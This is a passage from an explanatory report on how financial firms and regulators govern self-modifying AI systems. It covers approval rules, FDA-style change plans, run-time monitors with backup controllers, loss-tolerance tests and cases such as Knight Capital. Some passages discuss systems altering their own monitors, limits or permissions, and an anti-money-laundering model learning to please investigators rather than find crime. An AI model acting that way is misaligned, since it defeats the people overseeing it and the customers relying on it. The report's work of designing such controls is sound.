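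The formal guarantee requires a large improvement unless there are very many validation cases. Ignoring a constant factor, ε is about √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*), where *K* is the cap, δ is the accepted chance of error and *n* is the number of validation cases. With *K* at 100, δ at 5% and a million cases, ε is about 0.01, so a change would have to reduce the error rate by more than two percentage points. With 10,000 cases, it would have to reduce it by more than 20 points. For a neural network with a million weights, even a million cases would be too few for any change to be accepted. A firm could use a smaller margin, but it would lose the guarantee.

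The rule also assumes that the training, validation and future cases all come from the same unchanging source. Financial firms update models mainly because that source changes. A bank could collect new validation cases every month, but the guarantee would still not cover changes in the source after the test.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance, by contrast, uses software that monitors the complex system and switches control to a simple, thoroughly checked controller before the system can leave safe bounds. It does not involve showing that a change is good. Lui Sha described an influential version, called Simplex, in 2001. If a related system on American F-16 fighter jets predicts that the plane is about to hit the ground, it takes over, pulls the plane up, and then returns control to the pilot.

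Suppose a trading firm never wants its self-modifying system to hold more than £50 million of shares. The monitor checks the holding every second, and separate software prevents the system from buying more than £2 million of shares between checks. The monitor therefore hands control to the backup controller when the holding reaches £48 million, and the backup controller buys nothing and slowly sells. Unless share prices rise, the holding can't exceed £50 million, regardless of how the trading system has changed itself.

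The limit holds only if the monitor measures the holding accurately, the handover happens in time, and the trading system cannot alter the monitor, the backup or the data they use.

The firm can guarantee limits on its own actions much more easily than limits on its losses. If the shares fall by 20% before the backup can sell, a holding of £50 million loses £10 million. In a crash like the one in 2010, there may be few buyers at any reasonable price.

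The backup also has to be safe to use. A trading firm can usually stop buying, but a payment company that stops approving payments leaves its customers unable to pay. The payment company might instead return to an older fraud model or a few fixed rules, which would keep payments moving but let through more fraud. The monitor can also enforce limits only on what it measures, so a lending system could unfairly refuse one group of applicants while staying within its limits on total lending and predicted losses.

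### The kinds of self-change in use

Most of the self-modification that firms have described in live systems is minor. Stripe's software adjusts its blocking thresholds during an attack, and Amazon's FraudFox changes the weights it gives to existing fraud scores. JD.com's system goes further and retrains a language model when its acceptance rate falls, but this would not count as self-modification as defined here if an employee approves each new version before release. Amazon and JD.com are retailers, and a bank might have to meet stricter rules before making the same changes.

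Credit and compliance models more often change through periodic retraining, according to PYMNTS. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that some firms run two or three candidate models alongside the current one and send them a fraction of live traffic. *ChequeMark* (2026), which presents a model for detecting cheque fraud, recommends that falling accuracy trigger an alert and that retraining happen only after the relevant managers approve it. It also recommends recording which version of the model produced each score.

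Those records also help a bank explain each decision using the version of the system that made it. Ozechi found that after a fraud detector was retrained, explanations produced for the old version described the new one less accurately than new explanations did.

There is little public evidence that banks let live systems rewrite their own code or goals. Changes to an agent's memory may be more common than they appear, because a firm can introduce them without thinking of them as model changes.

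## What do regulators require when a model changes after approval?

Regulators usually let a firm change a model after approval, but the checks they require depend on what the model does. A European bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to a model it uses to calculate its capital requirements. A trading firm can test and authorise changes to its algorithms itself. Fraud models, which most need to change quickly, mostly come under general rules on technology and governance. Few of these rules deal in detail with systems that change themselves, and the most detailed procedure for approving such changes in advance comes from medicine.

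### Why approval fits self-changing systems badly

Validators test a particular version of a model. If a bank takes six weeks to validate a fraud model that updates every night, the model will have changed about 42 times before the validators finish their report. Nobody will have tested the version that is blocking payments by then, though the report may still be useful because most nightly changes are small.

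A regulator can require permission for each important change, approve limits within which the model may change, or leave the firm to monitor the results. Existing rules include all three approaches.

| Rules | What they cover | What happens when a model changes | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capital rules | Banks' own models for calculating capital | The supervisor approves material changes | Amendments sent to the European Commission in March 2026 |
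| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading algorithms | The firm tests and authorises substantial updates | In force since January 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals, among other uses | The provider reassesses a substantially modified system | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| UK statement SS1/23 | All models at banks that may use their own capital models | The bank monitors and revalidates | In effect since May 2024 |
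| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Models at federally regulated financial institutions | The institution reviews changes according to risk | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | AI at financial institutions | The institution manages changes according to risk | Proposed in November 2025 |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | AI at financial firms | The firm tests more and tells those affected | Final text in October 2026, voluntary |

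### Permission to change a capital model

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are. A lower estimate lets it hold less capital, so it has an incentive to change its models in its own favour.

EU law requires a bank to get its supervisor's approval before making material model changes, but only to notify the supervisor of other changes, according to iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) describes the same distinction for market risk models.

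The detailed IRB rules, in their original 2014 form, treat some changes as material by nature, such as a new definition of default. Other changes are material if they reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers or 1.5% for the bank's credit risk as a whole.

If a bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted assets, including €10 billion from a mortgage model, it needs permission for an update that cuts the €10 billion to €9 billion. That 10% cut is below the 15% threshold, but it lowers the bank's total by 2.5%, which is enough to require permission.

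If the mortgage model updates itself every week and each update cuts its figure by 0.4%, each update lowers the bank's total by only 0.1%. After 16 weeks the total has fallen by more than 1.5%, though no single update came close to the threshold. The rules forbid banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, but it is debatable whether this bank has done so. A supervisor could avoid that dispute by comparing the current model with the last version it approved.

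The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these technical rules, has been trying to reduce the number of changes that need permission. Its proposed amendments are in the *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026). The EBA sent them to the Commission on 30 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), and they become law only if the Commission adopts them. The EBA says the European Central Bank is also simplifying its own approval process.

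### Testing before a trading algorithm changes

Under EU rules on algorithmic trading, firms test and authorise their own algorithms and do not need a regulator to approve each one. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must test, away from its live systems, that the algorithm will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it will keep working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the release, and the firm must start cautiously, with limits on, for example, the value of orders and the number of markets.

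The firm must also record the date and nature of every material change, who made it and who approved it. When an algorithm adjusts its own weights, it is not obvious who made or approved the change. The rules also give no numerical threshold for a substantial update. Under one workable reading, the firm authorises the learning procedure and treats any change to its inputs, learning rate or limits as a substantial update. But the firm would then have to test the range of algorithms that the procedure could produce, which is much harder than testing one.

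### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its definition of an AI system, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection and lending to companies.

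The provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it, must check it against the Act's requirements in a "conformity assessment". For credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside body, so a bank that builds its own scoring model assesses its own work, though a regulator can examine the result later.

If the provider makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation in Brussels, explains the term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

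The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under *Article 43*, changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in its technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes at the time of the original assessment.

For example, a lender might document that its model will recalibrate every month with the same 30 inputs, and that the highest risk it accepts may move between 5% and 7%. It might also set a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between the approval rates of equally creditworthy men and women. A recalibration within these limits should fall under the exception. Adding data from applicants' phones or using the model to price life insurance probably would not.

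Many cases are less clear. CERRE gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants, another high-risk use. Routine retraining on new data of the same kind might change how well the system performs for different demographic groups. An employer might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's settings menu, which could alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A lender that changes its approval threshold would face the same uncertainty.

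CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broader definition means fewer reassessments later. But a lender that wrote only "the model may update to maintain its performance" would not have determined any specific change, so there would be nothing to assess. The breadth of the plan should depend on how much the lender has tested. If it has tested thresholds from 5% to 7%, it has little basis for allowing 10%.

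In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include criteria and lists of examples, as EU guidance on medical devices does. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's project. These companies would benefit from rules that let them update products easily, but small lenders would also benefit from a clear list of examples.

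For high-risk systems that keep learning, Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender whose model learns only from accepted applicants would have to address this risk, but the Act does not specify whether the lender must randomly approve some applicants it would otherwise reject.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review also reports. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

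### Supervision without permission for each change

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is more flexible. SS1/23, its statement on model risk management, does not ban dynamic recalibration, in which a model re-estimates its own parameters. But it expects banks to monitor whether the parameters remain valid and whether changed conditions call for recalibration, redevelopment or replacement. Banks also have to revalidate models periodically, with more attention to the riskier ones.

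A bank still has to decide how much a model can recalibrate before it is effectively a new one. One direct way to measure the change is to run the last validated version and today's version on the same 100,000 past applications and count the decisions that differ. If 300 differed, the validated version would still be a fair guide to the current one, but 8,000 would give the bank good reason to validate again, even if overall accuracy had not changed.

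Canada's banking and insurance supervisor explicitly covers AI in Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The supervisor recognises that some models can reset their own parameters, and it expects institutions to examine more autonomous models more closely. E-23 applies to insurers as well as banks, whereas the UK's SS1/23 applies only to banks and similar firms with permission to use their own capital models. A small British lender may therefore have more freedom to use a self-adjusting model than a Canadian insurer will have under E-23.

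The Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines include monitoring and change management among the controls that apply throughout an AI system's use, in proportion to the risk. The authority proposed giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final version.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board advised firms that use "dynamic updating" to monitor the updated models more often and more intensively, develop new tests, and check again for bias where needed. Firms should also tell the relevant people about updates.

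A hospital example from CERRE shows why telling people about updates matters. One AI system estimates the risk of an operation for each patient. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, its estimates may become more accurate but fall outside the range the other two were tested on. The update probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody has modified the others. A bank's loss forecast could go wrong in the same way after a change to the loan model.

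### How medicine approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach, the predetermined change control plan. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to submit a plan for future changes along with the device instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

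A plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the maker lists the changes it plans to make and states whether they will happen automatically and how often. The changes have to be specific enough to test, and they can't alter the device's intended use.

The modification protocol explains how, for each change, the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update, including what users will be told. The maker does not release an update that fails its test.

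In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests will control those risks. The maker also has to consider how the changes interact and their combined effect.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrated an earlier version of the idea with software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The maker had planned to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. It could do so without a new review because it had agreed on a test for that change in advance. If the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need the FDA to review that claim, because the plan did not include it.

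### What a plan for a fraud model might contain

Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day. Its fraud model scores each payment from 0 to 99 and blocks those that score 75 or more. It currently blocks about 2,000 payments a day, half of them legitimate. A hypothetical plan might allow the following changes.

| Change | Limits | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the blocking threshold | Between 70 and 85, by at most 3 points a day | On the previous day's payments, it would have blocked no more than 0.3% | The threshold stays where it is |
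| Retrain the model weekly | Same inputs and same type of model | It does at least as well as the last validated version on recent cases and on a permanent set of old scams, then runs silently for five days | The current version stays in use |
| Add an input, cover bank transfers or change the goal | Outside the plan | Full validation and approval by a person | The change does not go ahead |

The bank would also have to list which groups of customers, such as older people or those travelling abroad, it will check for wrongly blocked payments. It would keep the limits, the test data and the testing program where the model can't alter them.

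For the impact assessment, the bank could work out the worst result the plan permits. If separate software also enforces the 0.3% limit on live payments, the model can block at most 3,000 payments a day. A very bad update could block 3,000 legitimate payments a day, three times as many as now, while letting all the fraud through. The bank would have to decide whether it could detect and reverse such an update quickly, for example within an hour. That would reduce the number to about 125 if payments arrive at an even rate.

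A large attack could also exceed the limit. If criminals try 20,000 stolen card numbers in one day, a model limited to 3,000 blocks would have to let at least 17,000 attempts through. The plan therefore needs a procedure for attacks, perhaps an immediate alert to an analyst who can raise the limit for two hours.

The two permitted changes can also interact. If retraining raises most scores by four points, an unchanged threshold of 75 will block more payments than before. The bank should test the new model with the threshold it will use.

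The weekly updates would still be self-modification, so the bank's protection depends on how good its limits and tests are.

### What would not carry over from medicine

Regulators do not generally approve fraud models one by one, so the bank's own model committee, rather than a body like the FDA, would probably have to authorise the plan. That is faster, but the committee works for the bank, which benefits from the model. A supervisor could still ask to see the plan and the record of failed tests. If no update had ever failed, the supervisor should ask whether the tests were too easy.

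Fraud models are also harder to test than software that reads X-rays, because reports of fraud arrive late. The maker of X-ray software can ask several specialists to label new images within days. During the five days of silent running, the bank can count how many payments the new version would block, but it can't yet know how many of them were fraudulent. The weekly test therefore mainly shows whether the new version handles older fraud well.

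The FDA encourages device makers to tell users about their plans for changing a model, but a bank would do better to show the details only to its supervisors and auditors. Fraudsters, unlike diseases, can study the software that detects them. From a published plan, they would learn how far the threshold can move and how long a new trick might work before the next retraining.

A plan would be hardest to write for an AI agent that keeps its own notes. A rule such as "The agent may record useful lessons" is too vague to test. The bank could instead allow specific kinds of notes, such as a merchant's new address, and reject any note about refunds or approvals. That would lose some of the benefit of letting the agent learn, but the bank could check whether the agent had kept to the plan.

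### Changes made by an outside supplier

Even if a firm controls its own updates, the supplier may change the model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. OpenAI automatically moved customers to the new version if they had asked for "GPT-4" rather than a particular dated version. The same kind of switch could change how a model reads payslips or sorts complaints, although the study tested models that are now long out of date, on a task banks seldom need.

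CERRE lists as unclear the case where a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system and accuracy changes significantly. The update may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and substantially modifies it legally becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. The duty should help a lender get notice of updates to a credit model, but it doesn't apply to a fraud model.

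The EU's broader Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their technology, including fraud systems. Contracts for important functions must oblige suppliers to report developments that could materially affect the agreed level of service. Many such contracts measure availability and response time. A language model that answered just as quickly but misread more payslips might meet every target, so a bank would need to include accuracy targets too.

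Under SS1/23, British regulators expect banks to hold models from outside suppliers to the same standards as their own and to monitor the results. The Financial Stability Board's draft advises firms buying a generative model to find out first how much human oversight the supplier provides when it releases updates. This advice matters because most British firms in the 2026 survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about such systems.

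The simplest protection is for the bank to use a fixed version of the model and require the supplier to give notice, perhaps 90 days, before withdrawing it. The bank can then test the replacement alongside the old version. A supplier may refuse these terms, especially if the bank is small, and will eventually retire every version.

A bank can also check for unannounced changes, for example by giving the model the same 500 payslips every morning. If about five answers normally differ by chance from the previous day's, a jump to 30 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. A rise from five to eight could be chance, so the bank would miss small changes at first. It would also miss changes that affect only documents unlike the 500 payslips.

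### Whether prior approval freezes models

The objection that approval stops models from adapting is well supported for capital models. A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026) reports that the EBA itself said the large number of changes classed as material had strained supervisors. One aim of the reform was to reduce undue delays. Thiele, in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, puts the wait for approval at 12 to 18 months or more. He works for a consultancy and gives no figures for individual banks, but his complaint is consistent with the EBA's reasons for the reform.

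If a bank needs nine months to build a model and then waits 15 months for approval, the newest data in the model will be two years old when the bank first uses it. Long waits also give banks a reason to save up small improvements and submit them together. The supervisor then has to judge one large change, and if the new model performs badly, the bank will find it harder to tell which part caused the problem.

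A capital model should not adapt as fast as a fraud model, because it is meant to reflect average default rates over many years. If it adapted quickly to a boom, the bank could hold less capital just before a recession, then would need more when losses made capital hard to raise. Conventional credit scores also seem to lose accuracy slowly. A 15-month wait is still hard to defend for a routine correction, but a review lasting several weeks would probably do little harm.

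The objection mostly does not hold for fraud models, because the strictest approval rules do not cover them. If a bank takes three months to release an urgent update, the delay probably comes from its own procedures, which it could shorten with a plan like the one above. Dasari's results suggest that a model can adapt well without changing after every case.

Regulators can also make approval quicker by limiting what firms have to repeat. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to redo tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. A lender that replaced one data source might therefore have to retest accuracy and fairness, but not its whole record-keeping system.

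The 2026 amendments to the AI Act give some firms a reason to avoid changing their models. A credit-scoring system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore keep an old model for years to avoid the cost of complying, even if a redesigned one would be fairer or more accurate. Routine recalibration would probably not count as a significant design change, but the amendments do not define the threshold exactly, so a cautious lender might put off even modest improvements.

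## Which financial applications can tolerate a self-modifying system?

A firm can tolerate a self-modifying system if it can detect and stop a harmful change before losing more than it can bear. This is usually possible in marketing, and often in fraud detection, where many mistakes show within days. It is much harder in lending and insurance pricing, where mistakes can stay hidden for a year. In trading, mistakes can show within seconds but cost millions of dollars a minute. The risk also depends on what the system is allowed to change, since moving a blocking threshold by a few points is much safer than rewriting a spending limit.

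### Criteria for a test

No regulator seems to have published a test specifically for self-modification, but several have listed criteria for judging AI in general. ACPR (2020), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, named four that it called interdependent: appropriate data management, performance, stability and explainability. For example, retraining a model every night on new data may improve its performance but make it less stable and harder to explain.

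The Financial Stability Board's June draft has a longer list of features that can make a use of AI risky, including the system's autonomy, its access to other systems and sensitive data, the scope of its actions, how feasible human oversight is, and how easily performance degrades. The draft points out that an agent with an unimportant task can still do serious harm if it has access to sensitive data. A firm therefore can't assume that it is safe to let a system modify itself just because the system's job is minor.

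Neither list includes how fast losses mount or how long a mistake can stay hidden. Both matter more when a system changes itself, because the version in use may be one that nobody has tested. The test below combines these two factors with points from the published lists and the failures described earlier.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How soon do errors show? | Within hours or days | After a year or more |
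| Can the firm reverse them? | It can refund or retry | The money has gone |
| How fast do losses mount? | Slowly, or up to an enforced cap | Quickly, with no cap |
| Who judges the results? | People and software that the system can't influence | The system, or people who see only its summaries |
| What may the system change? | A threshold or some weights, within limits | Its goal, limits or permissions |
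| Does rollback work? | Staff have practised it | Nobody has tested the old version recently |
| Can an adversary shape the data? | Rarely | Fraudsters or rival traders can |
| Would other firms' systems err together? | Firms use different models and data | Many firms rely on one supplier |
| Do individuals have a right to reasons? | The system refuses nobody anything important | The firm must explain each refusal |

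A firm shouldn't just count the reassuring answers, because a trading system with eight of them could still ruin the firm within an hour if its losses had no cap.

### The loss a firm can bear

The questions about speed combine into one condition:

loss rate × (time to detect + time to stop) ≤ loss the firm can bear

The loss rate is how much more money the firm loses per day, or per minute, than it would have lost with the version before the change. The time to detect runs from the harmful change until a person or monitoring program identifies it. The time to stop runs from detection until the system causes no new losses.

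The figures in this table are invented.

| | Fraud model | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss per day | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Days to detect and stop | 3 | 250 |
| Total loss | £60,000 | £12.5 million |

The credit model approves £2 million of loans a day for 250 days, or £500 million in all. A harmful update raises the default rate by five percentage points, so an extra £25 million of loans default. The lender recovers half of that and loses £12.5 million. The daily loss is only 2.5 times the fraud model's, but the total loss is more than 200 times as large, mainly because the lender takes so long to notice the problem.

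The lender has to count each loss on the day it makes the loan, not when the borrower stops paying. Otherwise it would record almost no losses for months, and switching the model off would seem to end the problem when most of the losses had yet to appear in the accounts.

The fraud model's estimated loss of £60,000 assumes the bank notices the problem within three days. Some reports of fraud take 120 days or more to arrive, and a bank that waited for them would lose £2.4 million. It needs faster signals, such as a sudden fall in the number of payments it blocks. Customers' responses are another signal. ThinkBusiness' *Bank of Ireland credits AI with 25% drop in payment fraud losses* reports that 90% of customers confirm genuine transactions without contacting the bank. These confirmations should quickly reveal an update that flags too many genuine payments. They are less useful for detecting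 an update that lets fraud through, because the bank may never ask customers about those payments.

A firm can't know the loss rate of a harmful change in advance, but it can limit how much money is exposed to it. Suppose the lender allows the self-modifying model to lend only £100,000 a day and uses a fixed model for the rest. The same error would then cost £625,000 over 250 days. If every one of those loans defaulted and the lender recovered half, it would lose £12.5 million. A cautious lender would check that it could bear this larger loss, because five percentage points was only a guess about how bad the update might be.

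The condition also covers only one failure at a time. If the fraud model has five harmful updates a year, the annual loss is £300,000. A bank with several such models has to add up their losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The condition applies equally to changes that people make. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment, rather than a learned system, cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million in about 45 minutes. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

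Knight stopped using trading code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The code relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software to replace Power Peg. This software reused a flag, a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When customers' orders arrived with the flag, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

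Knight built up a net long position of roughly $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its loss averaged just over $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm that could bear a loss of $20 million would have had about two minutes to notice the problem and stop it. The average is only a rough guide, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed these positions.

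Knight could have noticed the problem before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up. But the screen did not show each account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and when they tried to roll back the software, they set off Power Peg on the other seven servers too.

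Stopping the problem therefore took much longer than noticing that something was wrong. Knight needed $400 million from investors within days to survive, and merged with the trading firm GETCO the following year. A firm with the same weaknesses would be no safer with a learned system, and might find the cause of a failure harder to identify, since there might be no faulty line of code.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, which supports having people review changes. But people had also planned and carried out this change, so a ban on self-modification would have made no difference.

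### What the loss calculation leaves out

A firm's estimate of the time to detect a problem depends on how well it judges results. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board advises firms to give monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system. That helps, but an independent analyst who reads only an agent's own log may miss what the agent left out, so the analyst also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as bank statements or customer complaints.

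A system that can change its own limits is a more serious problem, because the cap on losses then no longer holds. For that reason, no application should let an agent change its own permissions, its goal or the program that scores it.

Rolling back a system restores its earlier software but does not recover money already lost. The rollback has to restore everything that shaped the system's behaviour, including any notes an agent has written for itself. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests keeping versions of prompts and configurations, and the same practice could cover an agent's memory. The older version also has to be safe under current conditions, as Knight found.

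If fraudsters can influence the data, a firm should assume losses near the cap and slower detection, rather than rely on the average case. Accidental errors vary in size, but an attacker looks for the change that would lose the firm the most money and be hardest to notice.

A firm can't discover by itself whether its rivals' systems would make the same mistake. A fund might calculate that it could sell a bad position in ten minutes, but if 20 other funds use the same supplier's model and want to sell too, the sale could take all afternoon. A supervisor has a better chance of noticing the danger because it can ask many firms which suppliers and data they use.

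The loss calculation also leaves out the harm to customers. A lender that wrongly refuses 1,000 good applicants loses some interest, but the applicants may lose the chance to buy a car or a home. The right to reasons gives them some protection. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach the result.

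A lender could still use a model that changes itself, but if the model updated nightly, the lender would have to store up to 365 versions a year and be able to rerun any of them.

### The test applied to nine uses

The verdicts below are judgements for a typical large firm with working limits. Better or worse controls could change them.

| Application | When errors usually show | Can the firm reverse them? | What the system may change by itself |
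|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Days | Mostly | Which messages it shows, except offers of credit |
| Fraud detection | Hours to months | Often, by refunding or retrying | Thresholds and some weights, within limits |
| Trade execution | Seconds to a day | Rarely | Timing and size of orders, up to a fixed total |
| Market making | Seconds to days | Rarely | Quotes within narrow limits, but not the learning method |
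| Payments | Minutes to days | Often not | The route a payment takes, but not the payee or amount |
| Anti-money-laundering | Years, or never | No | The order in which staff see alerts |
| Insurance pricing | Months to years | Not until renewal | Very little without approval |
| Credit | About a year | No | Very little without approval |
| Capital models | Years | Only slowly | Nothing |

**Marketing** can tolerate a self-modifying system most easily. If a bank's app learns to show the wrong budgeting article, a few customers ignore it, and the bank sees fewer clicks the next day. Loan advertisements are riskier because people who are short of money may be the most likely to click on them, so a model that learns from clicks could come to target those least able to repay. The bank should therefore treat offers of credit as part of lending.

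**Fraud detection** has the strongest need for quick changes, and the bank can often undo a mistake. But it also faces the most determined adversaries. A reasonable compromise is to let the system adjust thresholds and weights within limits, and to have people approve new inputs and new kinds of rule.

**Trade execution** means carrying out an order that a person or another system has already chosen, so the size of the order sets a natural limit on trading. Suppose a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares at about £10 each, and separate software prevents the system from selling more. If a bad update makes the average price 1% worse, the fund loses £10,000. The fund can compare its price with the market average the same day. Knight's order router had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, so customers' orders did not limit its trading.

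**Market making** has no such natural limit, because the firm keeps offering to buy and sell on its own account. In October 2011, before its larger disaster, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data. One of its market-making desks mistakenly kept using that data to produce quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A self-modifying system that learned from false or manipulated prices could make a similar mistake. Market makers also watch one another's prices, which creates risks of collusion and shared errors. A firm could let the system adjust its quotes as the firm's holdings change, but test any new learning method before release.

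**Payments** differ from fraud detection because the system sends money instead of deciding whether to stop it. A payment company could safely let a model learn which card network is least likely to reject a payment, since it can retry rejected payments. It shouldn't let an agent learn whom to pay or when to skip approval. The Philadelphia Fed describes an employee in Hong Kong who wired money in 2024 after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. By the time anyone noticed, the money couldn't be recovered. An agent that had learned to trust the wrong sender could cause the same kind of loss.

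**Anti-money-laundering** systems get poor feedback. A bank reports suspicious customers to the authorities but often doesn't find out whether it was right. If its model learns from investigators' decisions, it can get better at predicting which alerts they will dismiss without getting better at finding criminals. Customers can't easily correct its mistakes either, because the law often forbids the bank to tell them about a report.

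Failures in transaction monitoring can last for years. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, prosecutors said that about 92% of its transaction volume had gone unmonitored for six years. The bank's own choices caused this, but a model that gradually learned to ignore a type of transaction might go unnoticed for just as long. A self-modifying system can reorder the alert queue if staff still see every alert or check a random sample from the bottom, but it shouldn't close alerts by itself.

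In **insurance pricing**, a mistake can look like success. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies a day and an update makes each one £50 too cheap. Sales rise because customers on price comparison sites pick the cheapest policy. If the insurer needs 180 days of claims to notice, it has lost £9 million even without the extra sales, and it generally can't raise the price until the policies come up for renewal. A model could also learn to break the law. Since 2022, British insurers have not been allowed to quote renewing home and motor customers more than they would quote an equivalent new customer. A model optimised only for profit would soon learn that loyal customers tolerate higher prices, and could charge them more.

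**Credit** fails several parts of the test. Defaults show up late, the lender can't take back a loan, and it has no repayment data on the people it refused. Applicants also have a right to an explanation. A lender could still try a self-modifying system in a small experiment under a strict cap. For the main loan book, scheduled retraining with human approval loses little compared with self-modification, because credit scores seem to lose accuracy slowly.

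The case for prohibiting self-modification is clearest for capital models. A bank benefits when its model produces a lower estimate of risk, errors may not show until a recession, and the losses can then fall on depositors or taxpayers. European banks already need permission to make material changes to these models.

### The bank whose agent proposes fraud rules

Australia's Commonwealth Bank has tried to combine quick adaptation with human approval. CommBank (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for new patterns in transaction and payment data, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it takes effect.

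CommBank reports that the agent helped develop or update three quarters of its card fraud rules, and that fraud losses were over 20% lower in the half-year to December 2025 than in the same period of 2024.

CommBank says only that its fraud detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the fall, not that the agent caused it. Its April 2026 announcement gives no start date for the agent, which may have been in use for only part of the period. The three-quarters figure covers only card rules, while the fall is in fraud losses generally. Helping to update a rule could mean anything from designing it to changing one number.

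Losses could also have fallen for other reasons. Criminals may have moved to other banks or other kinds of fraud. In 2025, Australian banks began introducing a service that checks whether a payee's name matches the account. Bank of Ireland credited a different system, from Visa's Featurespace, with a 25% drop in payment fraud losses, so losses can fall this much without a rule-writing agent.

A comparison with similar banks would help. If their losses fell by 15% over the same period, only about five percentage points of CommBank's fall would remain to be explained, and the agent would be just one possible cause. CommBank could get better evidence by applying the agent's new rules to a random half of its cards for a few weeks. It would also need to count the legitimate payments blocked in each group, because a bank can also reduce fraud by blocking more payments overall.

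Even a successful trial would not be evidence for self-modification as defined here, because people approve every rule. It would show that an agent can speed up the slow part of the work, finding a pattern and drafting a response, while analysts keep the power to refuse. How much protection the analysts provide depends on how carefully they review. CommBank does not give the share of proposed rules that they reject or rewrite, which would be useful to know.

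### Wider adaptation or a general ban

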